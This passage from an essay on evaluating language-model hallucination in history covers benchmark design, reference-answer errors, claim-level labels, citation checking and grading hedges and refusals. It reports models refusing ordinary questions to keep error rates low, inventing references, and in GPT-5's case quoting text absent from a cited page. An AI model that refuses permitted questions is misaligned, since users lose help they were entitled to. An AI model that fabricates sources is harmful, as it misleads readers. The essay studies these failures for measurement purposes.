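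A model can also get a low hallucination rate by declining too often. The Gemma models refused to discuss medicines, whether real or invented. Llama 3.1 405B declined 56.8% of the ordinary Wikipedia questions, compared with 4.1% for GPT-4o. A good test set therefore mixes invented names with equally obscure real ones, so that a model can't do well by declining everything unfamiliar.

It is difficult to prove that a historical name is invented, because no complete register exists of medieval monks or provincial pamphleteers. Graders could choose subjects with complete lists, such as British prime ministers, but a model will easily detect a made-up prime minister. More obscure subjects test the model better but are harder to check.

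### Selecting questions that models get wrong

Many benchmarks contain only questions that earlier models failed. One example is *HalluScore*, for which Alansari and Luqman first collected 1,500 questions. Most came from native Arabic speakers, whom they told to focus on false beliefs, names, numbers, rare knowledge and unanswerable questions, and a few were translated from TruthfulQA. Quality review and filtering left 1,153.

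Alansari and Luqman then put these questions to 17 models and dropped every question on which two or fewer models hallucinated, which left only 327. Many of the dropped questions were straightforward and factual. The models failed more often on similar names, exact numbers and misleading assumptions, so the researchers wrote 500 new questions around these weaknesses, bringing the total to 827. They didn't look at individual models' answers while writing the new questions, to avoid targeting a particular model.

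Under their rule, which does not count a wrong answer as a hallucination if it expresses doubt, factual hallucination rates on this set ranged from 25.15% for GPT-5 to 85.01% for Noon, an Arabic model. On the roughly 240 questions they labelled historical, the same two models had the lowest and highest rates, 29.17% and 90.42%.

These rates describe hard questions, so a teacher or a student can't use them to judge how often the models hallucinate in ordinary use. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much selection raised the rate. The 17 models average about 58% on the finished set. At most two of them hallucinated on each of the 826 questions dropped after testing, so their average on those questions was at most 12%. If the 327 questions that survived were about as hard as the finished set, the average over all 1,153 was between 16% and 25%, and selection would have more than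 doubled the rate. Even this lower average would overstate the rate in ordinary use, because the contributors were already looking for difficult questions.

The selection may also affect the ranking. Alansari and Luqman chose the 327 questions based on the failures of the same 17 models they then compared. They dropped questions on which only one or two models hallucinated, so a model with unusual weaknesses will look better than it should.

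The findings about question types are also somewhat circular. The paper reports that false premises and confusing wording led every model to hallucinate, while plain knowledge questions had the lowest hallucination rates. This is probably true, but the benchmark contains many misleading questions because they had already misled models, and it no longer contains the easy ones that most models got right.

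Hard questions are still useful, because a grader learns little about a model's errors if it answers nearly everything correctly. A set of 827 ordinary questions might contain only a few invented answers. But a grader who wants to estimate how often a model makes errors in practice needs a random sample of real questions, and should report that result separately from the result on hard questions.

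### Verifying the reference answers

For *HalluTruthQA-4K*, subject experts wrote the questions and checked each reference answer against reliable sources. Bekhouche and colleagues list books, atlases and encyclopedias among the sources for history, science and geography. Research assistants then reviewed each question's six possible answers to make sure only one was defensible. The team revised or removed questions that were ambiguous or had several defensible answers.

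*HalluLens* includes an ambiguous sample question, "Who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951?" President Truman relieved MacArthur of his command, but General Matthew Ridgway relieved him in the military sense of taking over his post. Unless the reference answer includes both names, a grader will mark one of two reasonable answers as a hallucination. Replacing "relieved" with "dismissed" would remove the ambiguity.

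Dates need similar care when graders accept both Hijri and Gregorian ones, as Bekhouche and colleagues do, because years in the two calendars do not line up. Bilharz made his discovery in 1851, for example, which overlaps with the Hijri years 1267 and 1268 because the second began that October. If the reference answer gives only 1851, a grader can't tell which Hijri year is right. The reference answer should name the calendar and include the month and day where the sources record them.

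Alansari and Luqman also removed questions that reliable sources answer differently, and they dropped law because the rules differ between countries. Each remaining question links to a source, typically Wikipedia or a government website. Others can easily check a single link, but an error on that page can go undetected without a second source.

Each question also comes with a short explanation of its answer, written by Gemini 2.5 Flash and reviewed by people. Gemini was instructed to assume that the answer was correct and not to question it. The resulting explanations are clear and a judge model can use them, but they are not an independent check on the answer. A grader who wants one can have someone answer the question without seeing the reference.

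Gao and colleagues used the most elaborate procedure, for ProHist-Bench. Six historians wrote 100 questions each, using 125 works of reference and scholarship, and the final set contains 400. At least one other historian reviewed every question, and a third settled disagreements. Two senior historians then checked the whole set. The team tried using language models to help write the reference answers, but the models misread terms and grammar in the ancient texts, so historians wrote every sentence themselves.

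### When the reference answer is wrong

Despite this procedure, the published paper contains a dating error. In the sample task mentioned earlier, Gao and colleagues ask for an essay by an examination candidate in the 46th year of Qianlong and give the year in brackets as "1749". The correct year is 1781. The Qianlong Emperor came to the throne in October 1735, but his era began at the following new year, so 1749 was its 14th year.

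The mistake may not have affected the scores, because it appears in the question and the essay does not require a modern date. The models may also never have seen the year in brackets, if it was added for English readers. In a reference answer, however, the same mistake would have penalized a model for correctly giving 1781 and rewarded one that gave 1749.

The last stage of the review could easily miss a few errors like this. The historians examined a random 5% of the data in depth, and if they found an error, they rechecked everything and drew a new sample. For 400 questions, that is a sample of 20. If eight of the 400 contained an error, the sample would miss all eight about two times in three, so the earlier full checks matter more than the clean final sample.

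References written by language models have errors too. Bang and colleagues checked a subset of their model-written reference answers and found 97.2% correct. If that share holds for all 5,000 questions in a test run, about 140 reference answers are wrong. These errors matter little for GPT-4o, which gave wrong answers to 45% of the questions it attempted. But they become a serious problem as models improve, because a model that answered everything correctly would still appear to hallucinate almost 3% of the time.

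Errors can also pass from one benchmark to another. Bang and colleagues report that TruthfulQA contains incorrect reference answers, and *HalluScore* includes questions translated from it. The reviewers of *HalluScore* may have caught any errors carried over, but translated questions still need to be fact-checked again.

A safeguard that takes little work is to recheck every question on which several strong models agree with each other but not with the reference. Sometimes the models share a misconception, and sometimes the reference is wrong, in which case the grader has to correct it and regrade every model's answer.

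### Contested history

Many historical questions have no settled answer. For example, estimates of the Roman Empire's peak population range from 50 million to over 150 million, according to *Large Language Models’ Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)* by Hauser, Kondor and colleagues. If the reference answer were 70 million, many historians' estimates would be marked wrong.

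*HiST-LLM* deals with a related problem, that historians infer many facts from indirect evidence. It uses about 36,000 data points on 600 past societies from Seshat, a database of global history. For each one, the model has to label a feature of the society, such as writing, as present, absent, inferred present or inferred absent. The inferred labels mean that direct evidence is sparse or lacking but indirect evidence suggests presence or absence.

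These codes let graders catch a fault that an ordinary reference answer would hide. Suppose no text survives from an early kingdom, but historians infer from the size of its administration that it used writing. A model that answers "present" reaches the same conclusion as the historians but overstates the evidence. It has not invented anything, and its answer may well be true.

In August 2024, Hauser and colleagues tested seven models on all four codes. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on each code. The models scored between 33.6% and 46.0%, and guessing would give 25%. With only "present" and "absent", they scored between 57.6% and 63.2%, and guessing would give 50%. Rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100, the best results were 28.0 with four codes and 26.4 with two. The best models therefore did poorly even when they didn't have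 to separate evidenced facts from inferred ones, though some of the others lost several rescaled points when they had to.

These reference answers are also provisional. Experts reviewed 14,000 of the data points, and graduate research assistants coded the other 22,000 under supervision. The team expects expert review to change less than 5% of the data, which could mean up to about 1,100 changes among the unreviewed points.

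Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, give each question two references. They collected 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions, mostly from the 20th and 21st centuries. For each event, they wrote a factual account based on mainstream scholarship and a revisionist account that a government or movement has promoted. Three judge models decide whether an answer is closer to the factual account. If it is not, they rate it from 1 to 4:

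- 1: it endorses the revisionist account.
- 2: it leaves out or softens the worst facts.
- 3: it treats the two accounts as equally valid.
- 4: it admits the main facts but hedges or contains small errors.

With neutral prompts, 10.6% to 31.6% of answers, depending on the model, were no closer to the factual account than to the revisionist one. No more than 4.2% of those answers endorsed the revisionist account outright, but omission was common. Claim-by-claim grading would miss much of this, because an answer that describes a famine as "agricultural difficulties" may contain no false claim. When the prompts asked for the revisionist version, the rates rose to 80.7% to 96.9%. These higher rates measure compliance with a request and should not count as hallucination rates.

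The scale has no level for fabrication. In 1957, a tank of radioactive waste exploded near Kyshtym in the Urals, and the Soviet authorities concealed the disaster. One prompt asked for a museum label about a significant industrial accident in the Soviet Union that year. A model described a dam failure that killed hundreds, which Ortu and colleagues identify as fictional. The scale would group this fabrication with omissions and false balance. The fault lies partly in the prompt, which did not name the accident.

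Ortu and colleagues do not treat their factual accounts as definitive, and no professional historians helped write them. The two accounts also cannot easily represent a dispute with three sides or one in which the mainstream view is changing. They suit cases of documented denial, such as the Kyshtym disaster, better than disagreements among historians about causes or numbers.

Most benchmarks avoid these difficulties by leaving out disputed questions. Gao and colleagues discarded questions that were too contested for stable criteria, and the Arabic benchmarks have similar rules. This makes grading more consistent, but the resulting rates apply only to settled history. They can't show whether a model presents one side of a debate as fact or invents a consensus.

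ProHist-Bench keeps some disagreement by listing different views on unsettled issues in its reference answers. Only 97 of its 10,891 criteria, fewer than 1%, concern bringing such views together. Models did worst on these criteria, with most meeting between 2% and 12% of them and the best meeting 23%.

Graders could instead keep disputed questions in a separate set. Each reference answer would list the positions that historians defend, the evidence for them and the limits of the dispute. For the Roman Empire's population, 70 million and 120 million would both be acceptable, but calling either figure certain would overstate the evidence. An answer of 400 million would be a knowledge error, and citing an imperial census that never took place would be a fabrication.

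## Checking each claim and each cited source

Whichever rule graders choose, they first need to know which parts of an answer are true. To find out, they split the answer into claims, separate the main answer from added detail, search for evidence on each claim, and label the claim supported, contradicted, unsupported or fabricated. Any sources the answer cites need further checks.

The constructed answer below responds to the question "Who discovered the schistosomiasis worm, and when?"

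> "Theodor Bilharz discovered the worm in Cairo in 1861. He found it during an autopsy that began at dawn. Ancient Egyptian mummies contain the worm's eggs, as he reported in 'Ein Beitrag zur Helminthographia humana'. He described the find for English readers in 'The Worm of the Nile Barges' (*The Lancet*, 1854)."

The German article is real. The detail about dawn and the *Lancet* article are inventions.

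### Splitting the answer into claims

The method goes back to *FActScore* (2023), which was first used on biographies written by language models. It divides a text into claims, which it calls "atomic facts", and gives the share of them that a chosen knowledge source supports. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) describes how SAFE (2024) works on other subjects too, rewrites vague references such as "he", and removes claims that don't bear on the question. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) objected in *VERISCORE* that both methods treat every claim as verifiable. Their method extracts only claims that evidence could plausibly prove true or false.

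*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) presents a more recent method, Claimify, which gives a language model three instructions. The model first selects the sentences, or parts of sentences, with verifiable content. It then looks for ambiguity, and finally breaks each clear sentence into claims that make sense on their own. If readers would probably disagree about what a sentence means, Claimify drops the whole sentence, even if part of it is clear. This prevents graders from checking a claim that the answer may not make. People who grade history by hand should still list the dropped sentences, because an ambiguous sentence can contain a wrong date.

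Removing a claim from its context can change its meaning and cause a checker to grade it wrongly. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a podcast episode about electric vehicles in which a guest, John Smith, supports government regulations. If the extracted claim is only "John Smith supports government regulations", a checker might find that he opposes them in health care and mark a true statement false. The same error can occur when a grader shortens "the king opposed the treaty in 1712" to "the king opposed the treaty" and then finds that he signed it a year later.

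It is also hard to know when to stop splitting. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains two claims, but Metropolitansky and Larson point out that someone could keep splitting until they reach "California exists". Nobody needs to check that, but an obscure person or event might not exist. A practical rule is to split until each claim can take only one label, and to write a separate existence claim for any person or event the grader doesn't recognise.

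The constructed answer contains eight claims. Three are in the first sentence: Bilharz discovered the worm, he did so in Cairo, and he did so in 1861. The second sentence adds two, the autopsy and the time of day. The third adds two more, that mummies contain the eggs and that Bilharz's article reports this. The eighth claim is about the article in *The Lancet*.

Only the discoverer and the year answer the question, and the grader can check both against the reference answer. Everything else is added detail, which the grader has to look up. Separating the answer from the added detail also shows how much of a long response is padding. In biographies written by six versions of a small model, Amatya and colleagues counted claims that were true but irrelevant to the prompt. For the five versions that wrote at length, between 178 and 223 of the 490 biographies contained at least one such claim.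 Some checkers, including SAFE, label irrelevant claims "irrelevant". It is better to record relevance separately from accuracy, because an irrelevant anecdote can also be false, and the label would hide that.

Graders should agree on the list of claims before anyone starts checking, because two graders with different lists can grade an answer differently even if they agree on every fact in it. When Amatya and colleagues ran the automatic VeriScore method twice on the same answers, it produced identical lists for fewer than half of them.

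### What a two-way label hides

Many checkers use only two labels. *DAHL* (Seo, Lim and colleagues, 2024) splits answers to biomedical questions into units and has an online model mark each one true or false. *FActScore* counts each fact as supported or not. *DeepFact* (2026), which checks long research reports, starts with three labels (supported, inconclusive and contradictory) but merges the last two for its final evaluation. In each case, the negative label can cover a wrong date, a true detail that the checker could not confirm and a book that does not exist.

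Four labels keep these apart:

- **Supported:** reliable evidence shows that the claim is true.
- **Contradicted:** reliable evidence shows that the claim is false.
- **Unsupported:** a proper search finds evidence neither for nor against the claim.
- **Fabricated:** the claim depends on a person, event, source or quotation that does not exist.

A contradicted claim about something real is a knowledge error, and a fabricated claim is a hallucination. Graders should count unsupported claims separately, because some may be hallucinations and some may be true.

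Many of the claims marked "unsupported" can be true. Amatya and colleagues had two people label 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected, so about a third of the rejected claims had adequate support. Treating every rejected claim as an invention would be wrong at least that often.

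The label also depends on which sources the grader searches. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about twenty percentage points for the versions that wrote long biographies, and the ranking of the versions changed. Passages from the articles supported only about two fifths of the claims that the web search had supported. Graders who record a claim as "unsupported" should therefore name the sources they searched.

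Human writing has gaps of this kind too. In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025) found that publicly accessible cited sources did not support about 27% of the annotated claims in the body text of Wikipedia articles about notable people. Many of these claims may well have support in works that the articles don't cite, so the finding does not show that editors invented a quarter of the content.

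*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also uses four labels, but different ones: supported, irrelevant, unverifiable and non-factual. Separating unverifiable claims from false ones clearly improves on using two labels. But a wrong year for Bilharz's discovery and a nonexistent discoverer would probably both be labelled "non-factual", so this scheme can't separate knowledge errors from fabrications either.

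Chronicles often conflict, for instance about the size of an army. This is a further problem for the original measure, which, according to *OpenFActScore* (2025), assumes among other things that sources don't conflict and that nobody could dispute whether a source supports a fact. As with the reference answers for disputed questions, graders should count a figure as supported if any historians defend it, and as contradicted only if none do.

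### Searching before writing "fabricated"

Failing to find evidence for something does not show that it was invented. Librarians face this problem when people ask for works a chatbot recommended. Emilia Marcyk of the Michigan State University Libraries told WCMU (2026) that she can't prove that a reference doesn't exist. She can only say, "If this were a real article, here's where I'd expect to find it", and report that it isn't there.

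How much an empty search shows therefore depends on where one searched. A journal's contents list covers everything in a volume, so an article missing from it was not in that volume, but no list covers every pamphlet printed in nineteenth-century Egypt. In 404 Media's *Librarians Are Being Asked to Find AI-Hallucinated Books*, the reference librarian Eddie Kristan describes searching the library's own catalogue first and then WorldCat, a combined catalogue of libraries around the world. Kristan becomes suspicious if a supposed book is in neither, but makes an exception for broadcasts, zines and other ephemera that libraries often don't catalogue.

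The table turns this into a rule for graders. The time limits are suggestions and assume that the grader can use a research library.

| Item named in the answer | Where to search | Time limit | When to write "fabricated" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal article | The journal's contents list for that volume and the neighbouring ones, then a general index such as Crossref | 15 minutes | The complete lists don't include it and no index has it elsewhere |
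| Modern book | A national library, WorldCat and the publisher's list | 30 minutes | It is in none of them, and lists of the author's works don't include it |
| Old pamphlet or local publication | Library catalogues, specialist bibliographies, and reviews or advertisements from the period | 2 hours | Only if something else shows that it can't exist, such as a printer who had not yet opened for business |
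| Archival document | The archive's own guides, then its staff | Until the staff reply | The archive confirms that the collection or reference number never existed |

If time runs out before the grader finds an answer, the label is "unsupported". The grader should record where they looked, which spellings they tried and when they stopped, so someone else can continue.

In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked two postgraduate students to check just over 120 claims about research papers. The work took about ten hours, or roughly five minutes per claim, and the main difficulty was understanding the papers. HalluHard's automatic judge searches the web up to five times per claim, collecting five possible sources each time, and stops early if it has enough evidence. It opens full texts, whereas SAFE reads only the short extracts on a results page and can miss a supporting passage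 in a footnote or table.

Some sources were real but are no longer available. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of citations by models with web search, includes a source that its owner took offline between the model's training and the test. Graders should look for an archived copy before they count such a page as missing. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which checks the medical summaries in Google's search results, uses the verdict "indeterminate" for this situation. The verdict applies when no readable cited page supports a statement but at least one cited page is unrecoverable, since the lost page might have supported it.

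Wrongly calling a reference fabricated has consequences outside benchmarks too. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), the machine learning conference ICLR used an automatic reference checker in 2026 and rejected papers with confirmed fabrications. The organisers reported that the checker had a significant false-positive rate. A person should therefore confirm every "fabricated" label before anyone acts on it.

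Claims about obscure historical matters are often the hardest to check. A published book usually exists in many copies and appears in several catalogues, but a letter or parish register may exist only once, in a box that nobody has described in detail. Popular Science's *Librarians can’t keep up with bad AI* quotes Sarah Falls of the Library of Virginia: "it is much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist." Names also change between languages and centuries, so a one-letter difference in spelling can make a search fail. Models are also more likely to be wrong about rare subjects, so these claims are often the ones that most need checking.

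Archives already receive requests for records that don't exist. The International Committee of the Red Cross warns in its *Important notice* that chatbots may invent catalogue numbers, document descriptions and whole platforms, especially where the historical sources lack the information. Scientific American's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* names two of the inventions, the *Journal of International Relief* and the International Humanitarian Digital Repository. These are relatively easy to expose because a real journal or public repository would leave traces elsewhere. A letter held in an archive would not, so only the archive could confirm that a cited letter doesn't exist.

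A benchmark on a single subject can reduce the uncertainty by setting in advance which sources graders search. For the questions on the Chinese imperial examinations, graders could search the 125 works that Gao and colleagues used for their reference answers. "Unsupported" would then mean the same thing for every grader, but it wouldn't show that a claim is invented, because a true detail may come from a work outside those 125.

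### Marking the error in the text

A label on a claim doesn't show which words are wrong. For *HalluTruthQA-4K*, Bekhouche and colleagues required each marked passage, or span, to be "minimal but complete", so it includes enough to identify the error and leaves out the correct text around it. In the constructed answer, the annotator would mark only "1861" in the first sentence, because Bilharz and Cairo are correct.

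Each span also needs a written explanation. For the span "1861", the explanation could be "Bilharz discovered the worm in 1851". To write it, the annotator has to state the evidence, so a reviewer can disagree with the reason as well as the label.

Annotators mark independent errors separately. If an answer gives the wrong verse of the Qur'an and also invents a quotation, they mark two spans and write two explanations. To tell whether two errors are independent, they can check whether correcting one would also correct the other. If an answer wrongly dates a discovery to 1861 and adds that this was ten years after 1851, the arithmetic is right and only 1861 needs marking.

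The guidelines also settle several boundary cases:

| Case | What the annotator does |
|---|---|
| The main answer is right but the supporting evidence is wrong | Labels the answer hallucinated and marks only the wrong evidence |
| The wording differs from the reference answer but the meaning is the same | Does not label it hallucinated |
| The Hijri and Gregorian dates identify the same event | Does not label it hallucinated |
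| The answer contains two independent errors | Marks two spans, each with its own explanation and, where available, an error type |
| The whole answer is unusable, nonsensical or irrelevant | Labels it hallucinated and marks all of it |

The last case is questionable because an irrelevant answer may be entirely true, and marking all of it as an error would not measure its factual accuracy. Graders who use the four claim labels can record that the answer missed the question and still label its claims supported.

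In the finished dataset, 1,789 hallucinated answers contain 2,419 spans, and 22.1% of these answers have more than one. Half of the spans are six words or fewer, and about 8% are a single word. Many of these answers are therefore wrong in only a few words, which a label on the whole answer would not show.

Graders cannot mark an omission as a span, because it has no text. To check for missing facts, they also need a list of required points, like the criteria that historians wrote for the examination questions.

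### Checking a cited source

A citation implies that a work exists, that the named person wrote it, and that its content is relevant. Checking these in order saves time, because if the work doesn't exist, the grader can skip the other two checks.

1. **Does the work exist?** If the search described above shows that it does not, the source is fabricated. If the search is inconclusive, the source is unsupported.
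2. **Do the author, title and date match?** If not, the answer has described a real work wrongly, and the wrong details are contradicted claims.
3. **Does the work contain the passage?** The grader looks for the quoted words or the stated finding in the cited edition, and then in the rest of the work in case only the page number is wrong.
4. **Does the passage support the claim?** If not, the answer has used a real work wrongly.

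It can be hard to tell whether a reference with a real author, a real journal and an unknown title is invented or is a real work described wrongly. Invented references often look like this. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes an earlier study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which the fabricated citations always combined real journal names with nonexistent article titles. One way to decide is to try correcting the reference. If changing the year or a word in the title leads to one obvious work on the same point, the answer has misdescribed that work. If the parts lead to several unrelated works, or to none, the reference is invented.

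If a quotation is genuine but credited to the wrong speaker, the attribution is contradicted. If the words appear in neither the speaker's collected works nor full-text databases, they may be fabricated, but this is hard to prove because they could come from a lost speech or an unpublished letter. Two accurate translations of a Latin sentence may share hardly any words, so the grader should compare the meaning with the original and object to the wording only if the answer claims to quote a particular translation.

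The last two questions in the list are the easiest to skip. *HalluHard* states that the question set SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The cited SimpleQA paper exists and the citation details are correct, but the paper requires questions whose answers do not change over time. Someone who checked only the reference would have approved the statement.

For questions about research papers, Fan and colleagues measured reference failures, where the cited work is wrong or can't be found, separately from content failures, where the source doesn't support what the model wrote.

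| Model | Reference failures | Content failures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| The same, with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| The same, with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Web search removed most of the bad references but left many claims that the cited sources don't support. Fan and colleagues say this is partly because the models could not open PDF files from the links they found. These models date from late 2025, so newer ones may do better.

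*OpenBioRQ* (2026) shows a similar gap in biomedical research. Three models gave 4,649 working references to real papers, but a judge model rated only 37.4% as fully supporting the claims they accompanied. It rated another 46.7% as partly supporting them and 15.9% as the wrong paper. A second judge model put the last figure at 10.6%. Calling the unsupportive references "hallucinated" would wrongly suggest that the models had made up the papers.

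A passage on the right subject can also mislead graders. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), a study of legal citations, replaced correct page numbers with wrong ones and asked models whether the cited page supported the statement. In one case, it replaced page 364 with page 371, which discussed competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and quoted a sentence that was not on the page. In about two thirds of the wrong citations it missed, GPT-5 claimed that the page expressly stated something it did not. A human grader can avoid this mistake by copying the supporting sentence into the record, and failing the citation if there is no such sentence.

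A source can also support a claim and still be unsuitable. *Verified Misguidance* contrasts a fabricated claim attributed to an authoritative source with an accurate report of an unsuitable one. If a model correctly repeats a legend from a tourist website, it hasn't invented anything or misused the page. The grader then has to check the legend against better evidence, and may label it contradicted even though the citation passed all four questions.

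### How often models invent references

In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often models make up references without web search. They removed one reference from each of 69 passages in published biomedical papers and asked the models for its title, authors, journal, year and an identifying number. They then searched PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar for every title the models gave, and checked possible matches by hand.

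Their rule counts a reference as fabricated if its title matches no paper in these indexes. By this rule, 55.4% of the 24,518 responses gave a fabricated reference. Another 30.9% named a real paper with a working identifier, 12.0% named a real paper without one, and in 1.7% the model declined. For the five models first released in 2026, the fabricated share was 35.3%. Across individual models, the share ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a small model. But Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52.1% of the time, and 21.3% of the references it did give were fabricated.

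The rule doesn't count invented details in real references. When the model named a real paper with a working identifier, it gave the right journal 97.1% of the time and the right year 95.8%, but the right list of authors only 51.7%. Usually the first author was correct and the model had made up the others. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the right authors for 78.7% of the real papers it found, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for only 28.7%. Counting only invented papers would hide this difference, because the two models found real papers in 77.6% and 76.6% of responses.

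A wrong identifier was also poor evidence that a work was invented. One model gave the exact title of a real study of fat tissue and the heart, but with an identifier that belonged to a paper on orthodontics. A grader who checked only the identifier would have called a real study fabricated.

These rates can't be transferred to history. The passages were difficult, since 50 of the 69 removed references were fabrications that had appeared in print, although adjusting for the mix of passages did not materially change the results. Rates also differ between subjects. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* cites a study of 13 models and 40 research fields in which rates ranged from 14% to 95% and varied by 51 percentage points between fields. Medicine also has unusually complete indexes. Topaz and colleagues acknowledge that their method could misclassify a real but unindexed work,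 and this would happen far more often with local history.

### What experts notice without a checklist

Even experts tend to overlook invented references. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) studied how scientists judge answers about papers they wrote. The answers came from Mixtral 8x7B, a small open model that received passages from the papers along with each question.

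In the first phase, two scientists on the research team wrote 68 questions and commented on the answers. The team sorted the comments into types of error. In the second phase, ten other scientists each wrote twelve questions about three of their own papers. They read the answers and said aloud what was wrong, then went through a checklist of 34 questions based on the first phase. The final schema has 20 error patterns in seven categories: incorrect answers, hallucinations, incomplete answers, misread questions, poor synthesis of several papers, formatting problems and system failures.

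Without the checklist, all ten scientists noticed places where the model had misinterpreted a paper, but only one noticed invented citation details. With it, eight did, according to the paper's table, although the text names only five. Some of the increase may be due to the extra time, because the checklist always came second. The scientists also found the checklist tiring, so a shorter one that covers mainly citations might work better.

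The schema is less useful for separating knowledge errors from fabrications because its hallucination category includes both invented terms and wrong definitions of real ones. For example, the model expanded BVI, which stands for "blade vortex interaction", as "boundary value problem". Martin-Boyle and colleagues count this as a hallucination, but both terms are real and any specialist could correct the mistake, so it is closer to a knowledge error. The category also includes a reference to page 13 of a ten-page article, which fits much better.

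The schema spreads misused sources across other categories. Mixing up which paper contains which finding counts as an incorrect answer, while crediting one paper's methods to another counts as a synthesis problem. Graders who want a single count of citation errors would have to collect them from several categories. The schema also comes from scientists and engineers, and Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that scholars in the humanities might add anachronistic interpretations and misrepresented historical contexts to it.

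### The constructed answer with its labels

The table applies the four labels to the answer about Bilharz.

| Claim | What the grader finds | Label | Text to mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilharz discovered the worm | The reference answer agrees | Supported | None |
| He discovered it in Cairo | Standard reference works agree | Supported | None |
| He discovered it in 1861 | The reference answer is 1851 | Contradicted | "1861" |
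| He found it during an autopsy | Histories of the disease agree | Supported | None |
| The autopsy began at dawn | No evidence for or against | Unsupported | "that began at dawn" |
| Egyptian mummies contain the eggs | Marc Armand Ruffer reported them in 1910 | Supported | None |
| Bilharz reported this in "Ein Beitrag zur Helminthographia humana" | The article is real but more than fifty years older than Ruffer's report | Contradicted | "as he reported in" and the title |
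| He published "The Worm of the Nile Barges" in *The Lancet* in 1854 | The journal's contents lists and the indexes don't include it | Fabricated | The last sentence |

The German article passes the first two questions about sources. It appeared in a zoological journal and consists of material from Bilharz's letters with comments by the zoologist Carl Theodor von Siebold. Citations date it to 1852 or 1853, so a grader should accept either year. It fails the third question because it contains no report of eggs in mummies. Such eggs have been found, so the statement about mummies and the statement about the article need separate labels.

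A two-way label would divide the answer into four supported claims and four unsupported ones. The unsupported claims would be a wrong year, a time of day that might conceivably be true, a real German article credited with a later discovery, and an article that never existed. An editor would handle each differently, by correcting the year, deleting the time of day, replacing the German article with Ruffer's, and removing the last sentence.

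The label on the last claim depends on the kind of publication. *The Lancet* has complete contents lists for 1854, so the grader can rule the article out. If the answer had called "The Worm of the Nile Barges" a pamphlet printed in Alexandria, it would still be an invention, but the grader would probably have to write "unsupported". Counts of fabrications in history are therefore likely to be too low, especially for the subjects with the poorest catalogues.

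## Grading hedged answers and refusals

The four claim labels record whether a claim is true, but not how firmly the model stated it. A model may warn that a date could be wrong, name two possible dates, ask what the user meant, or decline to answer. Graders need a rule for each case, because "perhaps 1861" counts as a hallucination under some rules but not others.

### Correct, incorrect or not attempted

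*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions, and three grades that several later benchmarks have reused. An answer is "correct" if it fully contains the reference answer and doesn't contradict it. It is "incorrect" if it contradicts the reference answer in any way, "even if the contradiction is hedged". It is "not attempted" if it neither fully contains the reference answer nor contradicts it.

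Haas and colleagues kept these grades for SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned subset of 1,000 questions, but rewrote parts of the judge's instructions. The original 2024 prompt marks wrong statements as incorrect even if they "have some hedging". Their 2025 prompt does so only if the hedged statement "commits to an incorrect answer". The prompts differ on answers that list several candidates without choosing one. Both include an example in which a model offers three different pairs of names for Barack Obama's daughters, one of them right. This answer is graded "incorrect" in the 2024 prompt and "not attempted" in the 2025 prompt.

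The table applies both prompts to answers A, C and E about the schistosomiasis worm and to three more constructed answers. The reference answer is Theodor Bilharz, 1851.

| Answer | SimpleQA (2024) | SimpleQA Verified (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| A: "Theodor Bilharz discovered it in 1861." | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| C: "I am not sure, perhaps 1861." | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| E: "I don't know." | Not attempted | Not attempted |
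| "Bilharz, perhaps in 1851, but I would have to check." | Correct | Correct |
| "Bilharz, in either 1851 or 1861." | Incorrect | Not attempted |
| "Bilharz, around 1850." | Probably not attempted | Probably not attempted |

The last row follows from an example in both prompts. In that example, the reference answer is 120,000, and "around 100k" counts as not attempted because it neither confirms nor contradicts that figure. Many historians would accept "around 1850", so graders who agree with them should write an acceptable range of years into the reference answer.

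Answer D invents a surgeon but gets the same grade as A and C under both prompts, so nobody can calculate a hallucination rate from the number of incorrect answers alone.

*Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) counts every response that doesn't match the reference answer as a hallucination. For short factual questions, it checks only whether the response contains the reference answer. "I don't know" would therefore count as a hallucination, while "1851 or 1861" would pass if the reference answer were "1851". By contrast, *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a failed exact match doesn't by itself establish a hallucination.

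Refusals can also contain errors. "No source records the year" is a false claim about the worm, unlike "I can't find the year," which makes no claim about it. Haas and colleagues had the judge grade each response ten times and read the ones whose grades varied most. They found that answers of this type often confused the judge. When asked how many years a character in the series *Severance* had worked in his department, for example, one model replied that the show doesn't give a number, although the reference answer was 7. Graders of historical answers should check any claim that evidence is missing, along with anything else the model adds to a refusal. Under both prompts, an answer is incorrect if the model says it doesn't know the names of Obama's children but that he has three.

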